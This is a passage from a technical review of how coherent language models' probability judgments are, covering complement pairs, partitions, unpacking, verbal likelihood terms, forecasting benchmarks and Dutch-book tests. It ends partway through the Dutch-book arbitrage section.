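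The signed average can be very misleading on its own, because totals above and below one cancel. For the 24 of Imel and Qi's claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the small open model Qwen3-4B had a mean signed deviation of 0.025 but a mean absolute deviation of 0.287. For the 24 supported claims the two figures were 0.349 and 0.365, so nearly all the error there came from totals above one, which reflects a lean towards "yes".

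None of these numbers shows which of the two answers is wrong, which makes the results of some studies hard to interpret. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the chances of success and of failure in 60 invented scenarios. Its "Skew" score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, in percentage points, and the paper interprets a positive score as optimism. But the sum doesn't depend on which answer is about success, so a model that overrates whatever it is asked about can get the same score as one that overrates only success. A model that always gives success 90% and failure 10% would score zero, even if those answers are far too optimistic. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This scores −15, which counts as pessimism. It seems safer to read the score as a lean towards "yes" or "no".

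### Jev and Qwen on the same 480 pairs

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to test Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers a yes/no question with a probability instead of text. They compared it with Qwen3.8-27B under both of the readouts described earlier. Of their 160 items, 100 paired a premise with a hypothesis and were labelled by whether the premise established the hypothesis (entailment), ruled it out (contradiction) or left it open (neutral). The other 60 paired a biomedical research question with passages of evidence and were labelled by whether the evidence supported "yes", "no" or neither. Each item had one complement pair for each of its three possible labels, which made 480 pairs in total.

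| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | Qwen3.8-27B, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean signed deviation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Above 0.5 for both statements | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Below 0.5 for both statements | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Total off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% of pairs | 66.5% of pairs | 11.9% of pairs |

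Qwen's two readouts also lean in opposite directions on individual pairs. In the token-probability readout, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in about two pairs out of five. For example, it gave "the label is entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. When it wrote its probabilities down, it was more likely to accept both.

More than one summary is also needed for the written numbers. Their sums were off from one by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but their average deviation was about twice as large. Qwen wrote only eight different values in 960 answers, and 70% of its answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. Pairs of such answers usually add up to exactly one, but two answers of 0.95 add up to 1.90, which is off by 0.90. Jev's errors were more frequent but much smaller. They were also mostly in the same direction, since its absolute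 deviation is only slightly larger than its signed one.

Jev and the written Qwen numbers have the same signed deviation, +0.054, but it comes from different types of question. Because exactly one of three labels applies to each item, coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for the three plain statements and 2/3 for their negations. Li and colleagues could therefore measure how far the probabilities for each type of question were off without knowing the correct labels.

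| Average answer minus its coherent value | Plain statement | Negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | −0.095 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written numbers | +0.009 | +0.046 |

Jev's probabilities were too high for plain statements and about right for negated ones. Qwen's written numbers were about right for plain statements and too high for negated ones, while its token probabilities were too low for both. The two entries in each row add up to the signed deviation, apart from rounding, so the deviation alone can't show how the error is split between plain and negated statements.

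Li and colleagues checked several other possible explanations for Jev's advantage, including confidence. A more confident model can look more coherent because answers close to 0 or 1 leave little room for deviation. They therefore selected the 253 pairs for which Jev's probability for the plain statement was within 0.10 of the probability from Qwen's token readout. On these pairs, the mean absolute deviation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. The gap of 0.229 is the same as in the full sample.

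Jev's own answers were more coherent when it was more confident. Its deviation averaged 0.142 when its probability for the plain statement was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's token readout improved little, from 0.296 to 0.272. In many of its most confident pairs, it gave a label almost no probability but also gave too little to the statement that the label did not apply.

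Double negatives appear to explain little of the deviation. "The label is not contradiction" and "the label is not negative" are awkward, and a model might take them to mean the opposite. When Li and colleagues removed these two labels, however, Jev's deviation fell only slightly, to 0.057, and Qwen's rose to 0.385 because Qwen had done best on the double negatives.

Something besides the word "not" seems to contribute to the problem. Qwen's token readout also gave too little probability to the complement when the question listed the two other labels instead of using "not". Imel and Qi tried the reverse change in three small open models, replacing "the token is blue" with "the token is not red" and making similar changes to their other pairs. The deviation grew for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B but shrank for Gemma-3-4B. In the same models, the deviation between complements was two to ten times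 the change caused by a paraphrase. Li and colleagues did not run a paraphrase test, so some of what they measured may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

### GPT-5 compared with people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports the strongest result in a model's favour. The researchers reused an experiment in which Huang and colleagues questioned Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Participants judged, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win each of three states, and then judged many combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. Imannezhad and colleagues put the same 78 questions to GPT-5, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025, in 553 sessions matched to 553 of the participants.

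For a single state, the sum of people's two answers differed from one by 0.248 on average, and the sum of GPT-5's by 0.00004. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so at most about seven of its 1,659 pairs can have failed to add up to 100%. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should also sum to one. People's totals were off by 1.250 on average and GPT-5's by 0.001.

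This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen results, because GPT-5 did not answer its questions in separate conversations. The six single-state questions came first, in random order, and before each answer GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers. When it reached the second question about a state, it could therefore still see its answer to the first and could have subtracted that answer from 100. The study shows that GPT-5 keeps its answers consistent within a conversation, but not that it would give answers that add up to 100 if two users asked it one question each.

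Imannezhad and colleagues included this limited memory to imitate human working memory. They argue that coherence should depend more on how a model generates its probabilities than on what it remembers, but they did not vary the memory's length to test this. The comparison with people is fairer, since people also answered the single-state questions in one block and still missed by 0.248.

People can be very inconsistent individually while showing little overall lean, so that human figure of 0.248 is compatible with the earlier experiments on doctors, traders and lawyers, in which complementary judgments summed to between 0.95 and 0.99. Those totals came from the averages or medians of different groups, so high and low answers could cancel. The figure of 0.248 averages each person's absolute deviation from one, so nothing cancels. If half the participants had totals of 1.25 and the other half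 0.75, the average total would be exactly one and the mean absolute deviation would be 0.25.

The wording also made the task easier in one respect, because GPT-5 never had to handle a negation. It was asked about "Biden wins Ohio" instead of "Trump does not win Ohio", and the chance of a third candidate winning a state is too small for the difference to matter here. Both questions name a candidate, and in a two-party race each name brings the other to mind. Support theory's critics found that people's totals moved closer to one when the question spelled out both possibilities, and candidate names may have a similar effect on a model.

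The 553 sessions differed in the persona GPT-5 was told to adopt, which copied the age, gender, education and home state of one participant (for example, a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio). Imannezhad and colleagues found at most weak evidence that these details affected how often GPT-5 made errors with combined events. The sessions are therefore better seen as repeated runs of one model than as 553 different judges. They also cover only six states, and so only six complement pairs. The result is very precise for those pairs but is weaker evidence about others.

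GPT-5 does not seem to have answered from knowledge of who won in 2020. On average it gave Trump a better chance than Biden in Georgia, which Biden won, and in Ohio, which Trump won, it put Trump's chance only about 36 points above Biden's. Imannezhad and colleagues also ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election, asking about "the Democratic candidate" and "the Republican candidate", and found no significant difference in complementarity.

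GPT-5's probabilities for single states summed to nearly one, as did its probabilities for combinations, but the two sets were not always consistent with each other. In 18.8% of its judgments of how likely two events were to both happen, it gave the combination a higher probability than at least one of the events alone, which is incoherent. People did this in 58.5% of such judgments.

### When the earlier answer is out of sight

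Potash questioned seven models in separate calls, and probabilities that should have summed to one still came close. The median error in the sum was between 0 and 0.02, depending on the model. These medians combine complement pairs with larger sets of alternatives, so they could hide some large errors. The prompts also contained records from which the models could work out the answer, such as how often a news source had been right before. A model that works out each answer correctly will be coherent without comparing its answers.

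Cho and Koshiyama's results fit this explanation. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, all the models reported it and the deviation was zero. When the models had to come up with a number themselves, all 16 had average totals above or below 100%. The table gives a selection of these deviations, where +10 means an average total of 110%.

| Model | Signed deviation, percentage points |
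|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, which was almost perfect on the election questions, so newer models do not automatically pass. The two results differ in the model, the subject and whether earlier answers were visible, so they can't show which difference mattered most. Li and colleagues tested the last difference for Jev and found that sending all ten questions about an item in one request changed its answers no more than repeating a request did. But Jev returns those answers together, so it may not use one answer to produce another, whereas GPT-5 could.

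Whether a model's deviation is positive or negative seems to depend partly on the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after this training. The signed deviation fell in all five Qwen models, for example from +16.1 to −0.1 in Qwen3-14B. It rose in all four Llama models, for example from −3.1 to +12.2 in Llama-3.1-70B. The comparison is less reliable for the two largest Llama models, because only about 60% of their answers before this training were in a usable format.

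Small models can give incoherent probabilities even when the prompt contains the answer. In one version of Imel and Qi's test, the prompt included an audit record, described as free of errors, that stated the token's colour. In 215 of 288 pairs, Qwen3-4B's two probabilities added up to exactly 1, and Llama-3.2-3B's did so in 210. The remaining pairs, about a quarter for each model, were incoherent. The other participants' probabilities, some of which contradicted the record, may have influenced the models.

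Adding evidence to the prompt can also reverse a model's lean towards "yes". Imel and Qi asked Qwen3-4B about each claim and its negation in 2,304 situations from a simulated discussion, and the two probabilities added up to 1.18 on average. When they put the original source text back into the prompt, the average fell to 0.89. A tester therefore can't measure a model's lean once and subtract it from later answers.

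### "Likely" and "unlikely"

Models often express uncertainty in words, and pairs of opposite words can be checked in a similar way. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions described. They repeated each question ten times and compared the averages with figures from 20 older studies of people. For each pair of opposites, the table shows how far the sum of the two averages was from 100.

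| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |

The models' totals were closer to 100 than people's, mainly because the models gave these words higher numbers, especially "unlikely" and "improbable". Individual models varied a good deal. For "unlikely" and "likely", the standard deviation across models was 5.37 points, more than the average gap.

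Petridis and colleagues call totals below 100 "sub-additivity". In support theory this would be superadditivity, since the parts sum to less than the whole. Probably neither term applies, because the questions were about the meanings of words, not an event. "Likely" and "unlikely" do not have to cover every case. An event with a 50% chance is neither, and someone who uses "likely" for about 70% and "unlikely" for about 15% has not contradicted themselves.

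The result matters for complement checks on verbal answers. Suppose a model calls an event likely and its negation unlikely, which is consistent. Converting the two words into numbers with the human averages gives a total of 85 rather than 100, so the check would record a deviation of −0.15 that comes entirely from the conversion.

### Cautious answers and the constant 0.5

Older models did badly on complement pairs. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven of them on uncertain claims, such as one about the average IQ of left-handed people. GPT-4o wrote most of the material, including the negations, and the researchers checked it by hand. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers, which reduces random variation.

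| Share of pairs whose total was off by more than | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (100 pairs) | 82% | 59% | 46% |
| Llama 3, 8B (400 pairs) | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| Average of the seven models | 86% | 72% | 64% |

Telling the models to think step by step barely changed the averages. The models date from 2024, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. Freedman and Toni reported only the size of the deviations, not their direction.

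Their prompt raises a problem that applies to newer tests too. It told the models to "feel free to err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities". If a model responds by moving every answer towards 0.5, it will look more coherent. Suppose it keeps only a fraction λ of each answer's distance from 0.5, so that p becomes 0.5 + λ(p − 0.5), and q changes in the same way. The new deviation is

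0.5 + λ(p − 0.5) + 0.5 + λ(q − 0.5) − 1 = λ(p + q − 1).

Halving the distances therefore halves the deviation. Answers of 0.90 and 0.40, which miss by 0.30, become 0.70 and 0.45, which miss by 0.15, although the model has learned nothing about the event. (Caution could also have the opposite effect, if a model responds by giving low confidence to both statements.)

At λ = 0 every answer is 0.5, so every pair passes. Imel and Qi point out that such a model is perfectly consistent and has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes. A model could also pass Li and colleagues' test by answering 1/3 to every plain statement and 2/3 to every negation. Matta and colleagues make the same point about calibration, which forecaster B achieved earlier by always stating the base rate.

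Confidently wrong answers can also pass the coherence test, like those of the earlier forecaster who was certain of one precise outcome. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the label with the highest probability was correct. Jev's was correct for 63.8% of the items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen's token readout, so Jev had not achieved its better totals by giving less informative answers.

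## Partitions and unpacked descriptions

A complement pair involves only two answers. Splitting an event into parts, or listing its parts in the question, allows three further comparisons. A model can resemble people on one of these and do the opposite on another, so it helps to treat them separately rather than as a single test of subadditivity.

### Three comparisons

Suppose event A happens exactly when B or C happens, B and C cannot both happen, and D is the only other possibility. In the bank example, A is a change in the interest rate, B is a rise, C is a cut and D is no change. The tester asks the model for the probability of each event in a separate conversation and computes three gaps, which are all zero if the answers are coherent.

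| Test | Gap | Bank example | Support theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | P(B) + P(C) + P(D) − 1 | +0.20 | Zero or above |
| Unpacking | P("B or C") − P(A) | +0.05 | Zero or above |
| Disjunction | P("B or C") − [P(B) + P(C)] | −0.05 | Zero or below |

The unpacking prediction is the theory's assumption that a packed description gets no more support than a list of the possibilities it covers. The partition prediction follows because someone who judges one part by itself packs the other parts together, which raises the judged part's probability. If a partition has only two parts, there is nothing to pack, and the two probabilities should sum to exactly one.

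Packing also explains why the probability judged for a list can be lower than the sum of the probabilities judged separately for its parts. This can happen even in the 1994 version of the theory, where a list's support equals the sum of its parts' support. In the natural-causes example, the list of three causes had a probability of 0.64, but the separate judgments summed to 0.739. The 1997 revision allows a larger gap.

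Subtracting the disjunction gap from the unpacking gap gives P(B) + P(C) − P(A), the comparison in the original cause-of-death experiment. In the bank example, this is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. A researcher who reports only this total can miss an unpacking effect in the wrong direction, as one model's results will show.

A partition sum above one is also weak evidence for support theory in particular. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, explains the same human pattern by random errors in recall. People's separate estimates for the parts of an event exceed their estimate for the whole by more as the number of parts grows, while their estimates for two complementary events sum to one on average. Errors that pull every estimate towards 0.5 would produce both results. If each answer keeps only a fraction λ of its distance from 0.5, the answers for n parts that should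 sum to one instead sum to

1 + (1 − λ)(n − 2) / 2.

Suppose a model gives cautious answers, reporting λp + (1 − λ)/2 when its underlying probability is p. If the underlying probabilities of n parts sum to one, the reported probabilities sum to λ + n(1 − λ)/2. For two parts this sum is always one, but with λ at 0.8 it is 1.1 for three parts and 1.4 for six. The sum can therefore exceed one, and grow with the number of parts, even if the model overlooks nothing. The unpacking test doesn't have this problem, because the pull toward one half affects the packed description and the list equally.

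### Three labels, asked one at a time

Li and colleagues ran all three tests on Jev and Qwen3.8-27B. The partition was the set of three labels. For the other two tests, the packed description was "the label is not X" and the list was "the label is either Y or Z".

| Average gap | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | Support theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition: sum of the three labels, minus 1 | +0.141 | −0.286 | Zero or above |
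| Unpacking: "either Y or Z" minus "not X" | −0.050 | −0.063 | Zero or above |
| Disjunction: "either Y or Z" minus the sum of Y and Z | −0.137 | −0.041 | Zero or below |

Jev's three separate answers summed to 1.14 on average and to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. People's judgments also tend to sum to more than one. Qwen's token probabilities were superadditive, summing to 0.71 on average and to less than one on 132 items. Neither support theory nor a pull towards 0.5 can produce a total that low.

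The result for Qwen depends heavily on the readout. When Qwen wrote its probabilities down, its average for a single label was 0.009 above the coherent value of 1/3, which implies an average sum of about 1.03. The sum was about 0.91 for the pairs of premises and hypotheses and about 1.22 for the biomedical questions. Li and colleagues did not collect written numbers for the lists, so the other two tests cover only the token probabilities.

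The three average gaps are not independent evidence, because each combines the average error for lists with the average errors for single labels and negations, which were already given for the complement pairs.

| Average error | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Single label, e₁ | +0.047 | −0.095 |
| "Not X", e₂ | +0.007 | −0.169 |
| "Either Y or Z", e₃ | −0.043 | −0.232 |

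The partition gap is 3e₁, the unpacking gap is e₃ − e₂ and the disjunction gap is e₃ − 2e₁. Jev's partition excess is therefore the same small error counted three times. Qwen's disjunction gap is negative even though its answers for single labels were too low, because its answers for lists were too low by even more.

These errors can also be used to check whether packing explains Jev's excess. If Jev overrated X because it packed the alternative, it should have underrated the alternative by the same amount. Jev gave a single label 0.380 on average, so the complement should average 0.620. The list "either Y or Z" averages 0.624, which is very close, but "not X" averages 0.674. A pull towards 0.5 also fits the list but not the negation. Each explanation therefore accounts for two of Jev's three gaps, and neither explains the reversed unpacking effect.

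The comparison used in the cause-of-death experiment would have hidden this. Jev's separate answers for Y and Z added up to 0.087 more, on average, than its answer for "not X", which looks like ordinary human subadditivity.

The reversal is concentrated in the premise-hypothesis pairs. The averages for each set of items imply a gap of −0.072 for Jev and −0.098 for Qwen on those pairs, but −0.014 and −0.003 on the biomedical questions. For one biomedical label, "affirmative", Qwen gave the list a higher probability than the negation, as people tend to do. Sensitivity to wording may also contribute to the reversal, since Jev's answers to the two descriptions of the complement differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the sums of its complement pairs differed from one.

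Qwen also gave "yes" and "no" together less than 80% of the next-token probability in 29.8% of the list questions, compared with 1.5% of the other yes/no questions. Rescaling "yes" and "no" to sum to one in those cases relies on a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the model's output. Perhaps Qwen tended to answer "is the label either Y or Z?" by naming one of the two.

Some answers were incoherent in a simpler way. Y can't be more probable than "not X" or "either Y or Z", because both include Y. Jev's probability for Y was more than 0.05 higher in 8.4% of such comparisons, and Qwen's was in 14.5%.

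### When "A or B" gets less than A

Models that read images make this error much more often. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested d3, a family of open models that answer multiple-choice questions about images with a probability for each option. They merged some options into one, such as "upper left or bottom right", and compared the merged option's probability with the sum of its members' probabilities in the original question. This is a disjunction test, except that the model sees all the options together.

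In a question about where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave the correct option, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. After "upper left" was merged with "bottom right", the merged option got only 0.31 and the model chose "center".

Across 3,427 merged options, the probability that model gave a merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of the probabilities it gave the members. In 31% of cases, it gave the merged option at least 5 points less than the most probable member alone. The figures were almost the same for questions the model originally answered correctly. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, had a smaller average shortfall, but still 5.4 points.

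One possible cause is a tendency to give every option an equal share. Merging two of four options leaves three, so a model that divided probability equally would lower the pair's total from 50% to 33%. A similar tendency may explain why the Stanford doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list of diagnoses but gave its four components a total of 69% on the long one. But this tendency can't make a merged option less probable than one of its members, because equal shares are larger when there are fewer options.

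Noh and colleagues measured an option's strength by dividing its probability by the total probability of the options left unmerged. Suppose A and B are being merged, A has a probability of 0.64, B has 0.04 and the remaining options total 0.32. The strengths of A and B are then 2 and 0.125, and averaging is one of several ways to combine them.

| Strength of "A or B" | Value | Resulting probability |
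|---|---|---|
| Sum (coherent) | 2.125 | 0.68 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.0625 | 0.52 |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The geometric and arithmetic means both put "A or B" below A's 0.64. For the four model sizes compared, the sum was the worst predictor of the merged option's strength. The geometric mean was best for the three smaller models and the arithmetic mean for the largest. The fit was rough, though. In the smallest model, the geometric mean was typically off by a factor of about 1.7, and the sum by about 3.1.

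A d3 model gives each option a score, and the option's strength grows exponentially with that score. Taking the geometric mean of two strengths is therefore the same as averaging the two scores, so the model seems to give "A or B" roughly the average of the scores for A and B. This resembles the suggestion that people sometimes average the support of the items in a list, as with Linda the journalist or realtor, though the similar results may have different causes.

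Rewording the merged options as "either", "one of" or "any of" made little difference, so the word "or" alone does not explain the result. Three general-purpose image models from the Qwen3-VL family also rated 23% to 31% of merged options at least 5 points below their most probable member. The average shortfall for these models was smaller, at 1.0 to 7.4 points, and much of their inconsistency came from sensitivity to the order of the options.

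Noh and colleagues named the members of every merged option in these tests. They never used a broader description such as "left half", so their results don't measure the effect of unpacking.

### Broad categories and hidden circumstances

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) comes closest to a test with packed categories, comparing the probabilities of broad categories with those of the specific labels inside them. Joy asked Jev and Laya, an open model with the same kind of output, to classify 2,500 short texts from three datasets. One question offered only the broad categories and another offered all the specific labels. In one dataset, customer requests fall into 10 domains with 15 specific requests each, so a domain's probability should equal the sum of the probabilities of its 15 requests.

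Joy measured the mismatch by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. This is how much probability would have to move between categories to make the two answers agree. If two categories get 0.7 and 0.3 directly but 0.5 and 0.5 from their members, the total variation is 0.2. The averages for the three datasets were between 0.219 and 0.349 for Jev and between 0.424 and 0.689 for Laya.

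These disagreements are large, but they can't show whether models underrate packed categories. The direct answers sum to one across the categories, and so do the totals for their members, so the average signed difference between the two is zero whatever the model does. Asking about one category at a time would avoid this problem.

Other differences between the questions could have contributed. Some specific labels are hard to interpret, such as "Entity: cremat", which stands for creative works. Laya's software also adjusts the confidence of its answers based on the number of options, and it sharpens them most when there are 11 or more. A long list of labels and a short list of categories can therefore give different totals even if the model's underlying scores agree.

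An event can also be split by the circumstances in which it might happen. Potash used the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(z₁)P(X given z₁) + P(z₂)P(X given z₂) + …,

where the circumstances z₁, z₂ and so on form a partition. One item concerned whether a textile plant would close, according to news sources of uncertain reliability. From the records in the prompt, one newspaper had a 0.258 chance of being careful. The chance of closure was 0.114 if the newspaper was careful and 0.374 if it was careless. The overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for all these probabilities in separate calls and compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers.

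The seven models' probabilities for the circumstances summed almost exactly to one, but some models had more trouble combining them with the conditional probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 did nearly as well when it had to work out which of three faults a machine had. But when the question concerned a claim with several linked parts and the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words, its average discrepancy was equivalent to nearly 20 percentage points around the middle of the scale.

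The models showed no common direction of error comparable to subadditivity in people. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than those implied by the event's parts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. A model that passes an explicit partition test can thus fail when it has to infer how the event divides, and the direction of the failure may depend on the model.

### All outcomes in one prompt

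Some benchmarks report almost perfect results on partitions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that draws its questions from a prediction market. The researchers scored accuracy and checked two kinds of consistency.

If exactly one of an event's outcomes can occur, as when many teams compete for a championship, the probabilities should sum to one. The mutual-exclusivity score is the share of such events whose probabilities sum to one within a small tolerance, though the paper does not give its size. Other outcomes form a chain of thresholds. Bitcoin can't finish the year above $220,000 without also finishing above $200,000, so the probability for $220,000 must not exceed the probability for $200,000. The threshold score is the share of neighbouring thresholds whose probabilities are in the right order, averaged over chains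 and events.

| Model | Mutual exclusivity | Threshold order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.994 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.994 | 0.901 |

Mutual-exclusivity scores ranged only from 0.993 to 0.996 across all 21 models and settings, while threshold scores ranged from 0.901 to 0.999. Yang and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of mature logical reasoning.

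That interpretation is too generous, given how the questions were asked. Each prompt listed all the outcomes of an event and asked for all their probabilities in one structured answer. By the last probability, the others were already in the model's context, so it could choose a number that brought the total to one. The prompt also gave the current market price for each outcome. Traders have a financial reason to keep the prices of rival outcomes adding up to about one, so a model could get a good score by staying near the prices.

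The narrow range of mutual-exclusivity scores suggests that nearly all the models failed on the same few events. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which outcomes were mutually exclusive, and it may have misjudged some of them, in which case a total other than one would be correct. The threshold score separates the models better, but it still rewards uninformative answers. A model that gives every threshold the same probability gets a perfect score, because ties count as correct.

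A model whose probabilities sum to one when a single prompt lists all the outcomes may give different probabilities when asked about each outcome separately. Jev's probabilities always sum to one when a question offers all three labels together. Li and colleagues found that these probabilities differed by 0.091 on average from Jev's separate yes/no answers for the same labels. The average difference for Qwen was 0.131. After the separate answers were rescaled to sum to one, the two sets of probabilities still differed by 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen, so both models must also divide probability among the labels differently depending on how they are asked.

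Someone who uses all the probabilities from one answer together, for instance to divide a budget between outcomes, may care only that they are consistent with each other. The Prophet Arena scores give little evidence that the probabilities will be consistent when an application asks about each outcome separately.

### Testing for forgotten possibilities

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 test unpacking in language models. Only Li and colleagues seem to have compared a description of an event with a list of its parts, and no one seems to have tried this with an open-ended category. Freedman and Toni compared claims with narrower and broader versions of them, which have different probabilities. Petridis and colleagues cite the unpacking effect but tested pairs of opposite words.

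In people, a list can raise a probability judgment by naming something they had overlooked, such as a hung jury or appendicitis. Li and colleagues' three-label questions could hardly have had this effect on models, because the definitions before each question already named "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Listing "neutral" and "contradiction" again, instead of asking about "not entailment", could only change the labels' prominence or the difficulty of the sentence. The reversed effect therefore does not rule out that models overlook possibilities when nobody names them.

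A stronger test would start from a category with no fixed list of members. Take the question of whether a particular port will close to all ships for at least a day next year. The tester could describe the event in three ways:

- Packed: the port will close for any reason.
- Typical list: it will close because of a storm, a strike or anything else.
- Atypical list: it will close because of an unexploded wartime bomb, a chemical spill or anything else.

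The lists need the catch-all "or anything else". Without it, they would describe narrower events than the packed question, and a lower answer would be correct. The question should also state the alternative in full, "as opposed to not closing for a whole day at any time next year", so that the model is less likely to read a list as a narrower question.

Both a typical and an atypical list are needed because possible explanations make different predictions.

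| If the model … | Typical list, compared with packed | Atypical list, compared with packed |
|---|---|---|
| overlooks unusual causes | About the same | Higher |
| takes a list to mean mainly the causes it names | About the same | Lower |
| averages over the causes in a list | Lower if the named causes are weak | Lower, probably by more |
| gives less probability to lists in general | Lower | Lower by about the same amount |

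The second row assumes that the unusual causes are less likely than the ones they displace. Mentioning the unusual causes outside the question would help to confirm the explanation. The 2001 experiment on pets did this with people, using a word list given beforehand. A tester could mention a chemical spill and a wartime bomb in unrelated background text, then ask the packed question. If the model had been failing to account for these causes, the probability it gives should rise.

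The same example can be used for the other two tests if its parts exclude each other. "A storm will close the port" and "a strike will close the port" could both come true in one year, so the tester should instead ask whether the main cause of the first closure will be a storm, a strike or something else. Adding "no closure" completes the partition, and each of the four questions goes in a separate conversation. The sum of the probabilities for the three causes can then be compared with the probability for the typical list, and the sum for all four possibilities with 1.

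A model that reasons at length before answering may list possible causes itself, unpacking the category before it gives a number. This complication did not arise in the human experiments. The model's answers to all three descriptions might then agree, even though the same model would show a gap if it answered immediately. Running the test with and without reasoning, and checking which causes the reasoning mentions, would show whether this happens.

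The test also needs new items, because models have probably been trained on psychological literature that contains "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" and reports the result. It needs many more items than the seven in the pets experiment. Asking a model about one port a thousand times would give a precise answer about that port, but asking a few times about each of a hundred different events would show more about how the model treats packed descriptions in general.

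## Dutch books: testing many answers at once

Each test described so far compares a few answers connected by a single rule, such as the probabilities of an event and its negation. A larger set of related questions has many such connections, and someone who checks them one by one may miss some. A Dutch-book test checks them all in one calculation. It treats a model's probabilities as prices for bets and looks for a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.

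### Why incoherent prices allow a sure profit

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a model gives the event a probability of 0.40, a bettor may buy the contract for 40 cents or sell it for the same price. A bettor who sells it must pay out $1 if the event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. A bettor who sells this person both contracts receives $1.02 and pays out $1 whichever is true, for a guaranteed profit of 2 cents.

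De Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, a Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) notes that the two directions of this result are sometimes called the Dutch Book Theorem and its converse.

Coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, the price of every contract equals its average payoff under that distribution, so any combination of contracts has an average profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive average profit, so there cannot be one.

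The other direction has a geometric explanation. Take an event and its negation, and plot a model's two answers as a point (p, q). The correct answers are (1, 0) if the event happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent answers are the points on the line between them. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 lie off that line. With more questions, each possible outcome gives one corner, and the coherent answers fill the solid shape with those corners. If a model's answers lie outside the shape, a flat surface can always separate the answers from the shape.

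The direction perpendicular to this surface gives the number of each contract to buy or sell. Every corner lies further in that direction than the model's answers do, so the bets pay more than they cost in every outcome. For the answers 0.5 and 0.6, the direction towards the line lowers both coordinates equally, so the bettor sells one contract of each kind, receives $1.10 and pays out $1.

### The largest guaranteed profit

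The profit from a Dutch book doesn't by itself measure how incoherent the answers are, because a bettor who multiplies every bet by ten also multiplies the profit by ten. Andrews and Sarkar therefore limit the bettor to one contract in total, counting both purchases and sales. The bettor can split this contract between events. The arbitrage profit is the most the bettor can guarantee within this limit.

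Calculating it requires the matrix M from the definition of coherence, which here shows the outcomes in which each contract pays. For the five questions about the central bank, M is the last three columns of this table.

| Event | Answer | Raise | Cut | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank changes its rate | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The bank leaves its rate unchanged | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The bank raises or cuts its rate | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
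| The bank raises its rate | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank cuts its rate | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let bᵢ be the number of contracts the bettor buys on event i, with a negative number for sales, and let pᵢ be the model's answer. If outcome j occurs, each contract on event i pays Mᵢⱼ and cost pᵢ, so the total profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The bettor chooses the stakes b to make t as large as possible, where

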